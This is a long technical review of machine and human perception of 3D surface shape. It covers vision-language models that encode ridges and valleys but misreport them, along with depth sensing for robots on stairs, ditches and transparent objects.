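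A network's resemblance to people also depended on the scenes. The correlation between networks' indoor and outdoor scores was only 0.28, so resembling people on one collection of scenes does not show that a network is human-like in general.

These findings are compatible with VGGT's success because the two studies compare different things. Bonnen and colleagues found that people and VGGT struggle with many of the same trials. Kubota and Fukiage tested whether people and networks misjudge distance in the same direction, which is a stricter test of whether they see alike. But the two studies used different networks, and judging distances to points scattered across a street or a room reveals little about the ability to tell whether a nearby surface is a bump or a dent.

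Networks that recognise objects also seem to use shading differently from people. According to *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, shading and shadows help people most when an object appears from an unusual angle and its outline is hard to interpret, but help networks most with familiar views. This suggests that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, whereas these networks match patterns of light and dark to images from their training. These networks were trained to name objects, so the result may not apply to networks trained to estimate depth.

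### Convex outlines inside general-purpose networks

Networks can also learn some information about convexity without any training on depth. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* examines 25 networks trained on other image tasks, such as naming objects, matching pictures to text or filling in missing parts. The researchers trained a probe to calculate the probability that each small patch of an image belongs to the main object rather than the background. The probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, so it can find only information that is fairly easy to extract.

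The researchers also tested the probes on the pictures described earlier, in which an arc separates two regions.

| Test and training of the probe | Accuracy across the 25 networks |
|---|---|
| Photographs, after training on photographs | 96–98% |
| Arcs, after training on photographs | 56–73% |
| Arcs, after training on arcs | 88–98% |

A probe also trained on photographs, but given only a patch's position, scored 53% on the arcs, so all 25 networks showed at least a slight tendency to treat the convex side as the object. Probes trained on arcs scored much higher, which shows that the networks held more information about the outlines than the first probes used. In photographs, an outward curve seems to be only a minor clue to which region is the object. Being surrounded by another region is a much stronger clue, and the best probe trained on photographs was 99% accurate on pictures that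 isolate it.

To test whether a network distinguishes bumps from dents, researchers would have to keep the outline fixed and train a probe on the shape of the surface inside it. Even then, a high score would show only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to produce an answer.

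## Why vision-language models misreport shapes they encode

The gap between the information in a network and its answers matters especially for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Most consist mainly of a vision component and a language model. The vision component divides a picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and processes the lists through many layers. The language model receives the results along with the user's question and produces an answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time.

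A vision-language model may misreport a surface's shape because its vision component fails to encode the shape, or because the readout, the step that turns the encoded information into an answer, loses it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which failure occurred.

### Ridges and valleys covered in dots

*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on pictures of a fold. Two flat surfaces covered in polka dots meet along a line, like the halves of a greeting card. The fold is either a ridge that points towards the viewer (convex) or a valley that points away (concave). The pictures contain no shading, colour or outline, so texture is the only cue. The dots at the fold look largest on a ridge, where the fold is nearest to the viewer, and smallest in a valley, where it is farthest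 away. If the dots are actually all the same size, each picture fits only one of the two shapes, unlike a picture of a shaded disc.

The researchers combined ten slants, ten fields of view and the two kinds of fold. The field of view, the angle that the picture fills at the eye, ranged from 5 to 60 degrees. The researchers made 2,000 pictures for training and 400 for testing, each with its own random arrangement of dots.

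They asked for the slant of the surfaces as well as the sign, and the correct slant depends on the sign. The distortion of the dots shows how far a surface tilts away from the line of sight to its middle, which is called the optical slant, σ. The physical slant, ρ, is the surface's tilt away from a flat screen straight ahead. The line of sight to the middle of each surface points a quarter of the field of view to one side, so

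ρ = σ − FOV/4 for a ridge, and ρ = σ + FOV/4 for a valley.

With an optical slant of 50 degrees and a field of view of 40 degrees, the physical slant is 40 degrees for a ridge and 60 degrees for a valley.

The human results come from a 2005 experiment by Todd, Thaler and Dijkstra, whose design Zhang and colleagues followed. People judged the sign correctly about 86% of the time on average. With a field of view of only 5 degrees, about the width of three fingers at arm's length, they did no better than guessing. They also underestimated slant, seeing on average about 0.56 of the true value, and ridges looked steeper than equally slanted valleys. But their estimates rose smoothly with the true slant.

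Zhang and colleagues first tested six families of openly available models. When asked simply whether the fold was a ridge or a valley, the models were right about 50% of the time, and a model typically gave the same answer about 90% of the time. Rewording the question, explaining how a fold changes the dots and supplying four labelled examples made no consistent difference. One model, Moondream, often answered −23 degrees, a number it had copied from an example of the answer format.

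The researchers then tested 12 more models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each had to give an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, with negative numbers for valleys and positive numbers for ridges. Although none of the surfaces was flat, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 0 for 274 of the 400 pictures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45 for 301 of them, and GPT-4o answered either 0 or −45 for 263. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern anchoring. No model's answers accounted for more than 16% of the variation in the true slant.

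The 12 models got the sign right between 46% and 58% of the time. Guessing on 400 pictures would usually give between 45% and 55%, so the best models may have done slightly better than chance. All of them did far worse than people, who were right 86% of the time.

### What the vision component encodes

To find out where the information was lost, Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model whose internal activity they could record. For each of the 32 layers of its vision component, they trained a probe to recover the shape from the layer's activity, averaged across the whole picture. They then tested the probes on new pictures.

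| Stage in Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy on the sign |
|---|---|
| Picture squares before any layer | 56.5% |
| First layer | 69.0% |
| Best layer, a little over halfway through | 99.5% |
| Last layer | 96% |
| Input to the language model | 96% |
| The model's own answers | 50% |

The optical slant was almost perfectly readable from the first layer, because it depends only on how the dots look locally. The sign became readable only in later layers, because finding it requires comparing dots in different parts of the picture.

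Three other models gave similar results. At the best layer, probes recovered the sign with 99% accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 100% in PaliGemma-3B and Chameleon-7B. Chameleon processes images and text in the same layers, and accuracy fell to 55% in its final layer. Zhang and colleagues interpret this drop as the model discarding the geometry when it generates language. However, the probe examined the positions that hold the image, while the model produces its answer from the positions that hold text. The information could have moved to the text positions in an earlier layer, so the drop is not decisive evidence that the model discarded it.

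The slant was also available to the language model. In three of the models, a single weighted sum of the language model's input predicted the physical slant with an average error of 10 to 15 degrees and gave at least 333 different values for the 400 test pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers took only three values and were wrong by 48.3 degrees on average, which is worse than the error of about 42.5 degrees from always answering 0.

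Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a single attention head was at fault. Attention heads are small units in a language model that carry information from one position in the input to another. Earlier work had found that disabling certain heads could stop a model from copying numbers out of its instructions. The researchers disabled each head in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's language model, one at a time, but this never made the answers vary smoothly with the slant. The cause may therefore be spread across many heads.

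### What training changed

Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B by continuing its training on the 2,000 labelled pictures. They adjusted only a small set of weights added to the layers that combine vision and language.

| Passes through the training pictures | Average slant error | Different answers given | Pictures that got the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3° | 3 | 208 of 400 |
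| 3 | 18.9° | 38 | 114 of 400 |
| 10 | 5.6° | 70 | 30 of 400 |
| 100 | 4.7° | 171 | 10 of 400 |

Accuracy on the sign rose from 50% to 96.8%. This is higher than people's 86%, but the model had trained repeatedly on pictures of the same kind. Most of its remaining errors occurred with narrow fields of view, where people also struggle. It mistook ridges for valleys more often than the reverse.

The slant answers still clustered around certain numbers after 100 passes. But the clusters were small and close to the correct values, so the remaining problem was rounding.

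### A failure of readout or unfamiliar pictures

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main fault is in the readout, and suggest that it may come from how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the exact next token, and an angle such as 42.5 is a string of separate tokens ("4", "2", ".", "5"). If the correct token is "4", the training penalty does not account for "3" being closer than "9". Training therefore does not directly encourage answers that change smoothly with the slant. Round numbers are also common in text, which may make a few of them default answers.

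This could explain the clusters of slant answers, but not the sign errors. "Ridge" and "valley" are ordinary words, and a model needs only one of them to answer correctly. A model that chose the wrong one must have failed to connect the information in its vision component with the right word.

A rival explanation is that the pictures are unlike anything in the models' training. Photographs usually show recognisable objects with shading and outlines, whereas these pictures have only dots. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) provides some evidence that familiarity matters. Models were asked which of three flat shapes matched a fourth after changes in rotation and texture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 79% of the time when the shapes were outlines of things such as cars and cats, but only 63% when they were irregular patches taken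 from photographs. People and a small network trained for the task made almost no errors with either kind.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the probes show the vision component handles the dotted surfaces well, so the pictures are not too strange for it to process. They also argue that training on thousands of such pictures should have eliminated the anchoring if unfamiliarity were the only cause, but some anchoring remained.

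The reply about training is more convincing for slant than for the sign. Fine-tuning took the model from guessing the sign to getting it right 96.8% of the time, as one would expect if it had only lacked practice. The probes had also learned from labelled pictures of folds, which the original model had not. With similar training, the model roughly matched the 96% accuracy of the probe on the language model's input.

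The two explanations are compatible, however, because a readout can fail for lack of the right training. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that a vision-language model can fail to recognise a concept that its vision and language parts each represent, if the paired images and text used to join those parts don't include it. Captions seldom mention whether a dotted surface folds towards the viewer, so a model could encode the fold and use the word "ridge" correctly in conversation without having learned to connect the two.

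Adding shading and outlines to the same folds, a test Zhang and colleagues propose for slant, could separate the explanations. If the answers improved without training, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. If they did not, the readout would seem to have a more general problem with surface shape.

### Other evidence of lost information

Similar gaps between encoding and answers appear in other tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether people and models can count the blocks of each colour in objects built from 10 to 15 blocks and shown from two opposite sides. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, and the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, a probe on the language model's input recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects, but the model's own answers were right for only 3.0%. Fine-tuning the language model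 alone, with the vision component unchanged, raised the share of correct answers to 68.6%, so the original vision component must have encoded most of what the model needed.

Learning to report a property did not ensure that the model used it to answer other questions. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model which colours were most common, it answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures, but 74.2% of the time when they gave it its own counts as text. By analogy, a model that has learned to answer "ridge" or "valley" might still fail to use that distinction when answering another question about the same surface.

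A habit learned from text can also override what the vision component encodes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests two Qwen models on pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts. The models often gave the usual number instead of the number shown. In 49.8% of these errors by the smaller model and 62.5% by the larger one, a probe partway through the language model gave the correct count a probability above one half. The usual number became dominant in later layers. The answers of 0 and −45 degrees could have a similar origin, but nobody has traced them through the language model in this way.

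*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether models changed their answers when images were altered. It focused on 83 examples chosen because one model's answers had barely changed. In each of six models, a probe on the vision component could tell altered from unaltered images with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the answers changed only 2% to 11% of the time. Because the examples were selected this way, the figures don't show how common the problem is.

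Probes can also mislead. Liao and Shen (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, replaced images with a plain grey rectangle and found that some apparently visual knowledge remained, because a probe had been detecting the model's default answer to the question instead of something in the picture. This problem hardly affects the probes of the folds, because the 400 pictures had a balanced mix of ridges and valleys, and only the picture showed which was which. Liao and Shen also found that for questions about depth, models could encode the correct answer but use it the wrong way round, and so score below chance.

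Having to answer in text may also contribute to the errors. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tests models that respond to instructions with pictures. They were asked for a map of surface normals, in which the colour of each point shows the direction the surface faces there. On 654 indoor photographs, Qwen-Image-Edit had an error of 20.5 degrees without any training for the task, compared with 20.9 degrees for Marigold, which had been trained for it. A picture can express a continuous range of directions more naturally than words can. However, image editors are different networks from the models in the fold experiment, and indoor photographs contain many more cues than dots do, so this result does not isolate the effect of answering in text.

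### Finding the odd disc out

Shading gives a somewhat different result from texture. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) adapted a test that psychologists have long used with people, in which the viewer searches for an oddly shaded disc. Each picture contained up to 18 shaded discs, with the target shaded in the opposite direction to the others. The task was to identify the quarter of the picture containing the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

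The study divided 90 people among three search tasks, and 30 did this one. They saw each picture for 1.5 seconds, while the models had no time limit.

| The target appears lit from | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| below | 91% | 73% |
| above | 81% | 55% |
| the right | 67% | 43% |
| the left | 63% | 38% |

GPT-4o was less accurate than people in every condition, but the order of difficulty was the same. Both did better with vertical than horizontal shading, and both found a target lit from below more easily than one lit from above. People tend to see the target lit from below as a dent among bumps, and naive observers in the older experiments also found that search easier.

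GPT-4o's accuracy changed little as discs were added, but Burden and colleagues do not regard this as clear pop-out because the accuracy was too low to suggest that the target stood out at once. When the shading was horizontal, the model chose the bottom-right quarter more than half the time, much as other models defaulted to 0 or −45 degrees when asked about slant.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B did worse overall, averaging 34% and 46%. Both did better with vertical shading, but only Claude did best with targets lit from below. Smaller models mostly scored close to chance.

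Burden and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned from photographs that light usually comes from above. The asymmetry fits that idea, but it does not show that the model represented the discs as bumps and dents. The instructions described every disc as a sphere, and the model only had to pick the one lit from the opposite direction. A simpler possibility is that photographs tend to be brighter at the top, where the sky or ceiling lights are, so a network could treat a disc that is dark at the top as unusual without encoding anything about its solid shape. Asking the model whether each disc bulges or recedes would be a more direct test.

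A model that has learned to expect light from above may still be poor at working out where the light comes from in a particular scene. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing an object's shadow from real photographs and asking whether it should fall to the left, to the right or downwards. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-5 scored 46.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 50.8% and people 85.7%. With the shadow left in, the two models scored 81.7% and 88.6%, so they could usually report a shadow's direction when they could see it. Such models would have trouble using the rest of a scene to decide whether a shaded patch is a bump or a dent, unless the light came from the direction they expected.

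Morita and colleagues found that image generators were better at placing the missing shadow. A vision-language model answered better when it first had a generator draw the shadow and then described the result. These findings again suggest that training on pictures can teach regularities about light that training to produce text does not.

### Models released since mid-2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether models released since mid-2026 can tell a ridge from a valley in the dotted pictures, or a bump from a dent in shaded ones. The scores of 46% to 58% therefore cover only models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may do better, but tests of related abilities give only indirect evidence about whether they do.

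The closest test, *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), is of how objects are arranged in depth. Dan made scenes of simple solids on a flat floor and asked questions such as whether a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. The widths in the picture suggested the right answer in half of the questions and the wrong answer in the other half. With the "medium" set of scenes, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the widths suggested the right answer and 61% when they suggested the wrong one. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All three models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly when Dan gave them the objects' coordinates and exact definitions of the relations, so their difficulty was in getting the layout from the picture rather than in reasoning about it.

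Dan also asked the models to give each object's position as seen from above. Their maps mostly kept the order of near and far objects but compressed the distances between them. In two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe could recover the positions from inside the language model about as well as from exact measurements of the picture. But these models' maps kept only about a quarter to a third of the true depth relative to width, so the loss between encoding and answer is not limited to polka dots.

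These errors are unrelated to the sign of curvature, because squashing a solid does not change it. All of Dan's solids were also convex, so the test could not show whether a model confuses convex with concave.

Depth in general is still difficult for newer models. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists scores on PerceptionBench, a collection of visual questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on depth and three-dimensional perception and 76.7% on locating things in a picture. Claude Fable 5 scored 51.5% and 70.4%.

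A test of material recognition suggests that vision-language models have particular difficulty with shape. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) asked people and open models which of two objects was made of the same material as a third. Some of the objects were spheres covered in bumps or ridges. When the lighting changed between the pictures, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 79.9% and people scored 77.3%. When the shape changed, the model fell to 74.1% while people rose to 83.1%. People seem better at separating the effects of a surface's shape from those of its material, which a viewer must also do to read shape from shading.

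## What robots can be expected to see

A robot needs to measure distances to put a foot, a wheel or a finger in the right place. It seldom has to classify a surface as convex or concave, but it can do so from accurate distances.

Some robots don't need to see the surface. In *STEP* (2026), a humanoid robot walked backward up and down stairs that its camera could not see, and completed all 20 trials. The robot in *Tactile sensing enables vertical obstacle negotiation for elongate many-legged robots* (2025) climbed a pile of shifting cylinders by touch and reached the top in all five trials. Feeling the way works if a wrong guess leads only to a stumble. At the edge of a deep ditch, the robot would feel the drop too late, so it has to judge the shape in advance.

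### Moving the camera sideways

Suppose a camera looks at a round patch whose rim is 50 cm away. The middle of the patch either bulges 5 cm towards the camera or sinks 5 cm away from it. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at depth Z shifts in the image by

fb/Z

pixels, where f is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. With f = 600 and a step of 5 cm, the shifts are as follows.

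| Point | Depth | Shift in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a bump | 45 cm | 66.7 pixels |
| Rim | 50 cm | 60.0 pixels |
| Middle of a dent | 55 cm | 54.5 pixels |

When a robot's camera moves sideways, nearer points shift more in the image. A patch is a bump if its middle shifts more than its rim, and a dent if its middle shifts less. The direction of the light doesn't matter, provided the surface has enough visible detail for the program to follow individual points.

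The comparison also works on a slanted surface. On any flat surface, 1/Z changes at a constant rate across the image, so a point halfway between two others shifts by the average of their shifts. A shift larger than the average means the surface bulges between the two points, and a smaller one means it is hollow there. Misjudging the length of the step multiplies every shift by the same factor, so it doesn't change the answer.

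Two cameras side by side provide the same information without any movement. A laser scanner measures depth by timing a pulse of light, and a difference of 5 cm changes the round-trip time by a third of a billionth of a second. Touch can also distinguish a bump from a hollow, because a finger touches the middle of the bump 5 cm before it reaches the level of the rim. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that shape from shading is ill-posed for a passive observer but well-posed for one that can control its sensors.

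The effect weakens quickly with distance. If the same patch is 5 metres away, a 5 cm step makes the middle of the bump shift only 0.06 pixels more than the rim, which is too little to measure reliably. A step of half a metre would raise the difference to 0.6 pixels. To judge a distant surface more reliably, a robot should therefore take a longer step or move closer.

A second view can help a machine tell a crater from a mountain. Han and colleagues tested Marigold, Wonder3D and Depth Anything on two images of Mars, one at a time. Each model returned only a crater or only a mountain, although both readings fit. A lander that relied on the wrong reading would expect the ground to rise where it falls. *Geometric Foundation Model Distillation for Efficient Lunar 3D Reconstruction* (2026) tested a network on two views of a lunar crater. The network recovered the hollow correctly under all three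 lighting directions, but the test covered only one scene.

### Ditches, potholes and stairs

Robotics engineers call ditches, potholes and downward steps negative obstacles. They are harder to detect than objects that stick up, because the ground in front hides most of the hole. The table compares a box 50 cm tall with a hole 50 cm wide, both seen by a camera 1 metre above level ground.

| Distance | Angle filled by the box | Angle filled by the hole | Visible part of the hole's far wall |
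|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.6° | 1.0° | top 10 cm |
| 10 m | 2.8° | 0.27° | top 5 cm |

Doubling the camera's distance reduces the apparent height of the box to half and that of the hole to about a quarter. From 5 metres away, the camera cannot distinguish a hole 15 cm deep from one 3 metres deep, because it sees only the top 10 cm of the far wall in both cases. A better camera would measure that strip more precisely but still would not show the bottom.

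In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023), an off-road vehicle with a top speed of 5 metres per second braked sharply at some ditches because the downward slope came into view late. A human driver who already knew the ditches slowed down more comfortably. Avoiding every ditch, however, can make the route longer. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), the vehicle identified a ditch it could jump at high speed, which cut its detour by 68% on a 40-metre task compared with a planner that went around.

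Potholes cause trouble for several kinds of sensor. *VIDAR-Based Road-Surface-Pothole-Detection Method* tracks points in the image as the car moves, much like the sideways step, and found 13 of 15 potholes in a simulation. *Comfort-Oriented Pothole Traversal Using Multi-Sensor Perception and Fuzzy Control* adds a single laser beam to a camera because the image alone gives poor depth, but if the beam misses the deepest point, the car may cross too fast. Ultrasound can fail altogether, as in *Application of a YOLOv8-Based Monocular Ground-Plane Intersection Method to Pothole Detection*, where the hollow deflected the echo away from the receiver.

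Getting closer helps a robot detect surface features. *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025) describes a mine inspection robot that looks for drilled holes with a laser scanner. In simulation, about 5% of its detections failed, mostly at distances of 3 to 6 metres and very rarely within 3 metres. The designers therefore have the robot start detailed laser processing at 3 metres.

How much vision helps a robot on stairs depends on how irregular or steep the stairs are. *StairMaster* (2026) tested a four-legged robot on hollow stairs, which have gaps between the steps, with 30 trials per staircase. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a humanoid on irregular outdoor stairs.

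| Stairs | Controller with a depth camera | Controller without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow, 37° | 93% | 47% |
| Hollow, 55° | 63% | 0% |
| Irregular, outdoors | 93% | 20% |

The controllers differ in more than their sensors, so vision may not account for the whole gap. Training quality also matters. When the StairMaster team trained their controller without realistic errors in the depth images, it succeeded on only 50% and 17% of the hollow-stair trials, hardly better than the blind controller on the gentler staircase.

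Descending stairs can be harder for a robot than climbing them. In one set of ten trials in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid climbed stairs successfully eight times but descended them successfully only six times. In another set, it succeeded every time in both directions.

### Rims, cavities and glass

To lift an open cup by its wall, a gripper puts one finger inside and one outside. If the cup is upside down, the same movement drives a finger into its base. A robot that reaches into containers therefore needs to tell a cavity from a bulge and to know where the rim is.

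Glass makes this difficult even for a depth camera. Light passes through the cup, so the camera may report the distance to the table behind it or return no reading. Depth-completion networks are designed to repair the depth map using the colour image. *MIR-Depth* (2026) compares several of them on transparent containers. With three of the older networks, the planned grasps hit the tabletop or missed cavities that had collapsed in the depth map. The new network recovered the rims well enough to plan a grasp on them.

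Two other experiments counted successful grasps. In *HDCNet* (2025), a robot made five attempts at each of nine transparent or reflective objects. It succeeded 15.6% of the time with raw depth and 75.6% with completed depth, but it grasped one reflective box only once in five attempts with each. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), completion raised the number of successful grasps of a transparent cup from 12 to 16 out of 20. The robot could not grasp a transparent storage box with raw depth, and it still failed in half of its 20 attempts with completed depth.

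These depth readings are wrong or missing, whereas the picture of a shaded disc is accurate but ambiguous. A second view may not help with glass, because both views may show the background through it.

### Control models with added depth

π0 is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Most such models learn from ordinary colour images, and several groups have tried adding information about three-dimensional shape.

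*G³VLA* (2026) adds camera geometry to π0. *GeoBridge-VLA* (2026) adapts a smaller model, SmolVLA, to use geometric information without a depth camera. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supplies the model GR00T-N1.5 with features from VGGT, the multi-view network that matched people at comparing objects. In the table, LIBERO, RoboCasa and RoboTwin are collections of simulated tasks.

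| Model and test | Success without added geometry | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 84.6% | 88.1% |
| π0, RoboCasa | 34.2% | 37.1% |
| π0, RoboTwin, easy | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| π0, RoboTwin, hard | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 60.0% | 70.9% |
| GR00T-N1.5, RoboCasa, three cameras | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| GR00T-N1.5, RoboCasa, one camera | 17.2% | 21.5% |
| GR00T-N1.5, real humanoid | 22.2% | 27.8% |

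Most of the gains are modest, and chance can produce differences of this size. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 50-trial test on one model ten times, its success rate ranged from 12% to 28%. Of their three comparisons in the table, only the one with a single camera was statistically significant. This result fits the geometry of the sideways step, since a model with several cameras may already get some depth by comparing views.

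The VGGT features most clearly helped the real humanoid at the start of the task. The robot reached and touched the object in 84.4% of trials with them and 57.8% without them. It then often failed to grasp or place the object, so the improvement in overall success was small and could have been due to chance.

Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube using colour images with or without depth. Complete depth raised success by about 10 percentage points, and most of that gain remained even when the noise was 20 times that of a real camera. But the gain disappeared when gaps covered about 16% of the wrist camera's depth image, a figure estimated from the real camera's readings.

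The arm's controller had learned to ignore depth data when it came with a map marking the gaps. Filling each gap with the nearest valid depth and marking it as valid restored most of the benefit. The opposite problem arose when a controller was trained on complete depth data and gaps appeared only in use. With two of the three image networks tested, it scored 14 and 27 points lower than a controller that had never had depth data.

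General-purpose models can also control robots directly. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra operate a simulated two-armed robot. They used a separate network to estimate depth from each colour image and showed the estimates to the model. With these estimates, the number of times a gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes, but the overall score rose only from 39.8 to 42.4. With exact depth from the simulator, the score was 46.0.

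The estimated distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but their order from near to far was nearly correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model needed the order rather than the exact distances.

The model did even better when it could write code to calculate positions from the images, often by combining the lines of sight from two cameras. Its score rose to 50.3, although the researchers also removed a limit on the number of decisions. On one arrangement of a task where tubes had to be put into a rack, the score rose from 40 to 100.

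### How much time a robot has

The robots in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) carry out a new command every 50 milliseconds. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) reports that a vision-language-action model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds to process its input, but describes one that runs 30 times a second on a consumer graphics card. If a model takes 120 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 12 cm, nearly half the depth of a typical stair, before it can act on the new image.

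In *DPL* (2025), a humanoid robot tested before its controller's final training stumbled eight times in ten stair trials, mainly because its depth readings were delayed and slightly displaced.

Such delays may not show up in command rates, because many models produce a batch of movements from one image. The model in *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) takes 70 milliseconds per image, so it processes only 14 images per second, although it could in theory supply about 285 movements per second. Published speeds may also leave out part of the delay. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 decisions per second, but this excludes the time needed to prepare the images, transfer them and move the robot.

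Depth perception need not be the slow part. The two-camera networks that Jiang timed would leave most of a 50-millisecond period for other work. But *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) reports turning off a large model's depth-reasoning option because it was too slow to control a walking robot.

### What to trust from one camera

A single camera can usually show which of two well-separated objects is nearer, and a neural network can often infer the shape of a familiar object such as an upright mug. Identifying a shallow dent in a plain wall is much riskier, because the answer may depend entirely on an assumption about the light. A robot should check an apparent dent from a second position or with another sensor before acting on it.

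A robot approaching a hole in the ground should slow down until it can see the bottom, whatever sensor it carries. When handling glass or polished metal, it should treat depth readings as doubtful and confirm its grasp by touch. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, the gripper's fingers stopped at an opening of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the commanded 0.24. This difference and the force on both fingertips showed that the robot was holding the tube.

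A model's verbal description of a surface is weak evidence of how well a robot will handle it. Vision-language models can encode a fold correctly and still misname it. In many vision-language-action models, a separate component produces the movements from the model's internal activity, so the word can be wrong and the movement right, or the reverse.

Even direct evidence of what a model encodes does not predict its success well. Yang and colleagues found that a probe on GR00T-N1.5 recovered depth with a typical error of 0.73 metres, compared with 0.41 for VGGT, yet supplying the VGGT features did not improve the three-camera results. The software around the model can matter more. GPT-6 Astra's score on precision tasks rose from 9.4 to 25.0 when Wang and colleagues limited each movement to 20 control steps so that the model could look again.

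### Testing for the sign of curvature

A useful test makes the robot act on the shape. A tester could light a dome and a bowl of the same outline, colour and depth, once from above and once from below, and have the robot touch the middle of each. The pattern of errors shows what the robot relies on to judge shape.

| What the system does | Dome, light above | Dome, light below | Bowl, light above | Bowl, light below |
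|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes a bump | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Assumes light from above | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Measures the shape | right | right | right | right |

The first two systems both score 50% overall, so the results for each combination matter more than the average. The second system would get a perfect score on a test that used only overhead light. The trials should also include flat patches and saddles, to identify systems that can choose only between bump and dent. They should cover the distances and materials that the robot will encounter in use.

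If the system has a depth sensor, the tester should also check whether it uses the readings. Rasool and colleagues did this by replacing the depth image with one from another scene. Success fell by 8 to 33 points for cube-picking controllers trained on complete depth images, but by no more than 2.4 points for those trained on depth images with gaps. A controller that performs equally well with the wrong depth image is not using the depth readings, so the sensor will not help it when the colour image is ambiguous.

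The number of trials should depend on how serious a mistake would be. A robot that succeeds 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that it misjudges fewer than one ditch in 100 would take 299 correct judgements in a row, under conditions like those in which it will work.
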